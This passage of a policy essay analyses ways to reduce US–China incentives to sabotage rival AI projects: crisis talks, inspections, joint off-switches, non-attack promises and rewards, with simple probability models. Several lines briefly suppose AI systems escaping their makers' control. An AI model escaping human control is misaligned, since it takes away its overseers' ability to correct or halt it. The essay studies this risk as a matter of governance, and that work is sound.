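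Crisis communication mainly changes p, the probability a government assigns to its rival's project being dangerous. If officials can ask about a suspicious project and get a convincing answer within hours, they have less need to act on a guess. But a dishonest rival could use the talks to gain time. Suppose the talks would settle whether a project is dangerous, but the chance of successful sabotage starts at 50% and falls by three percentage points each week they continue. In the earlier example, where the project has an even chance of being dangerous, the calmer state can talk for more than six weeks before an immediate attack would have been better, while the frightened state can talk for only about 12 days.

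According to 蕃新聞, President Trump and President Xi discussed AI safeguards in May 2026 and agreed to further dialogue, and in early September officials were preparing the first formal talks. Regular meetings could help the two governments understand each other's fears. But in a crisis they would also need officials who could answer at short notice and knew what their own country's companies were doing.

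### Inspections and shared off-switches

Inspections could lower suspicion (p) more reliably than conversation, but they also let a rival learn where a project is and how to damage it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that transparency may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. Suppose inspections reduce the calmer state's suspicion from 50% to 30%, below the 40% threshold at which it would prefer to attack. If the inspectors also learn enough to raise the chance of successful sabotage from 50% to 80%, the threshold falls to 25%, and the state still prefers to attack.

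In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why such inspections would also be hard to negotiate. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI look almost the same, and inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government business or avoid exclusion from profitable markets. Such a cartel could reduce fear of hidden weapons, but it would do less about an intelligence recursion, which a company could run on its ordinary civilian hardware.

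A government that trusted a joint off-switch could wait, even though it would be just as suspicious as before. This would remove most of the pressure to carry out sabotage before losing the chance.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends this idea to many countries. It would share the power to halt dangerous projects between an international body that controls computing resources and every participating nation. This makes it harder for one country to escape control, but it also means more governments could halt a harmless project by mistake. If ten governments each had an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 18%. Requiring two governments to agree would cut this to under 2%. But allies often share intelligence, so they might well make the same mistake.

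### Promises not to attack

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage at the centre of MAIM with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, also calls for better intelligence on foreign AI and its dangers, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, which includes the ability to retaliate.

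The promises would make an attack more diplomatically damaging for the attacker and give each government less reason to fear being attacked first. Mazarr accepts that trust is too low for promises alone to solve the problem. They would be most useful against missile strikes, where everyone would know who had broken the promise. A state that expected its cyber sabotage to remain secret would lose little by promising and then cheating.

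A promise that worked would have a different drawback, because it would protect a racer as well as a careful developer. If the United States and China promised not to attack each other's AI projects, China would give up the right to stop an American project even when it believed the United States was close to a decisive advantage. China might accept that bargain while it thought it could keep up, but it would have a strong reason to break its promise once it thought it was losing.

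Mazarr proposes keeping either side from losing by a large margin. But even if two countries stay roughly level, each may overestimate the other to be safe. If each assumes its rival is three months further ahead than the evidence suggests, both will think they are behind and speed up. The investment Mazarr wants for reassurance could then accelerate the race.

His strategy is better suited to a gradual transition, in which he expects a series of separate dangers, such as AI-designed pathogens, systems that escape control and attacks on infrastructure. Destroying a rival's datacentres would do little to stop a terrorist with a pathogen, whereas better disaster recovery and cybersecurity would help no matter who caused the emergency. If an intelligence recursion instead produced a sudden lead, resilience might not improve quickly enough, and the promise not to attack would be hardest to keep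 when it mattered most.

A narrower promise might be easier to keep. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, Rehman suggests that nuclear powers might rule out some kinds of tampering with AI linked to nuclear weapons. False data or corrupted signals could damage the safeguards that keep such an AI under control, which would endanger the attacker too. Both sides would therefore have a reason to keep the promise even if they distrusted each other, but it would leave most AI projects open to sabotage.

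### Making peace worth more

Mueller describes three approaches to preventing attacks on AI projects, which he calls protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward. The first makes attacks less likely to succeed, partly by hardening the projects and partly by striking the rival's means of attack beforehand, which could itself start a war. The second makes attacks have worse consequences for the attacker. The third makes leaving the project alone more attractive.

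For the second approach, Mueller thinks a threat to hit the attacker's own AI industry would often be too weak, because a state losing the race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". The victim would therefore have to threaten something more valuable. One way to make that threat believable is to place AI facilities near cities, so that any attack would look likely to escalate. Delaney, by contrast, thinks supporters of MAIM should want remote sites.

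Rewards could include joint AI development, technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms, or more openness about American plans. Mueller suggests that even a project shared only among American allies might reassure China, if it expected the allies to restrain Washington. If access to American technology is worth 10 to China, and China would lose it by attacking, the harm China expects from attacking rises from 20 to 30. Its threshold for attacking then rises from 40% to 60% if China is the calmer state in the model, and from 10% to 15% if it is the frightened one. Shared technology could also narrow the gap and so reduce the loss China fears.

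Rewards carry risks for the country that gives them. Technology that helps a rival keep up may also help it attack, and the rival might learn that threats bring more rewards. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour, because a state that has already received everything has less to lose by attacking. He also warns that reputations change slowly, so China may not take American restraint as a sign of good intentions.

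The political climate in late 2026 was not very favourable to sharing. In September, Anthropic's CEO called on the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry hit back (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

Mueller's least demanding suggestion is that a country leading the race should avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its military power. Rivals that expect less from AGI have less reason to attack. But American officials have only limited influence over those expectations, because AI companies have a strong incentive to promise investors a technology that will change everything. Delaney, by contrast, thinks supporters of MAIM should want China to worry more about a race to superintelligence. The two aims are compatible if Chinese leaders come to fear losing control of AI without fearing American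 domination. That would be difficult to achieve, because a technology powerful enough to escape its makers' control would also look powerful enough to make them dominant if they kept control.
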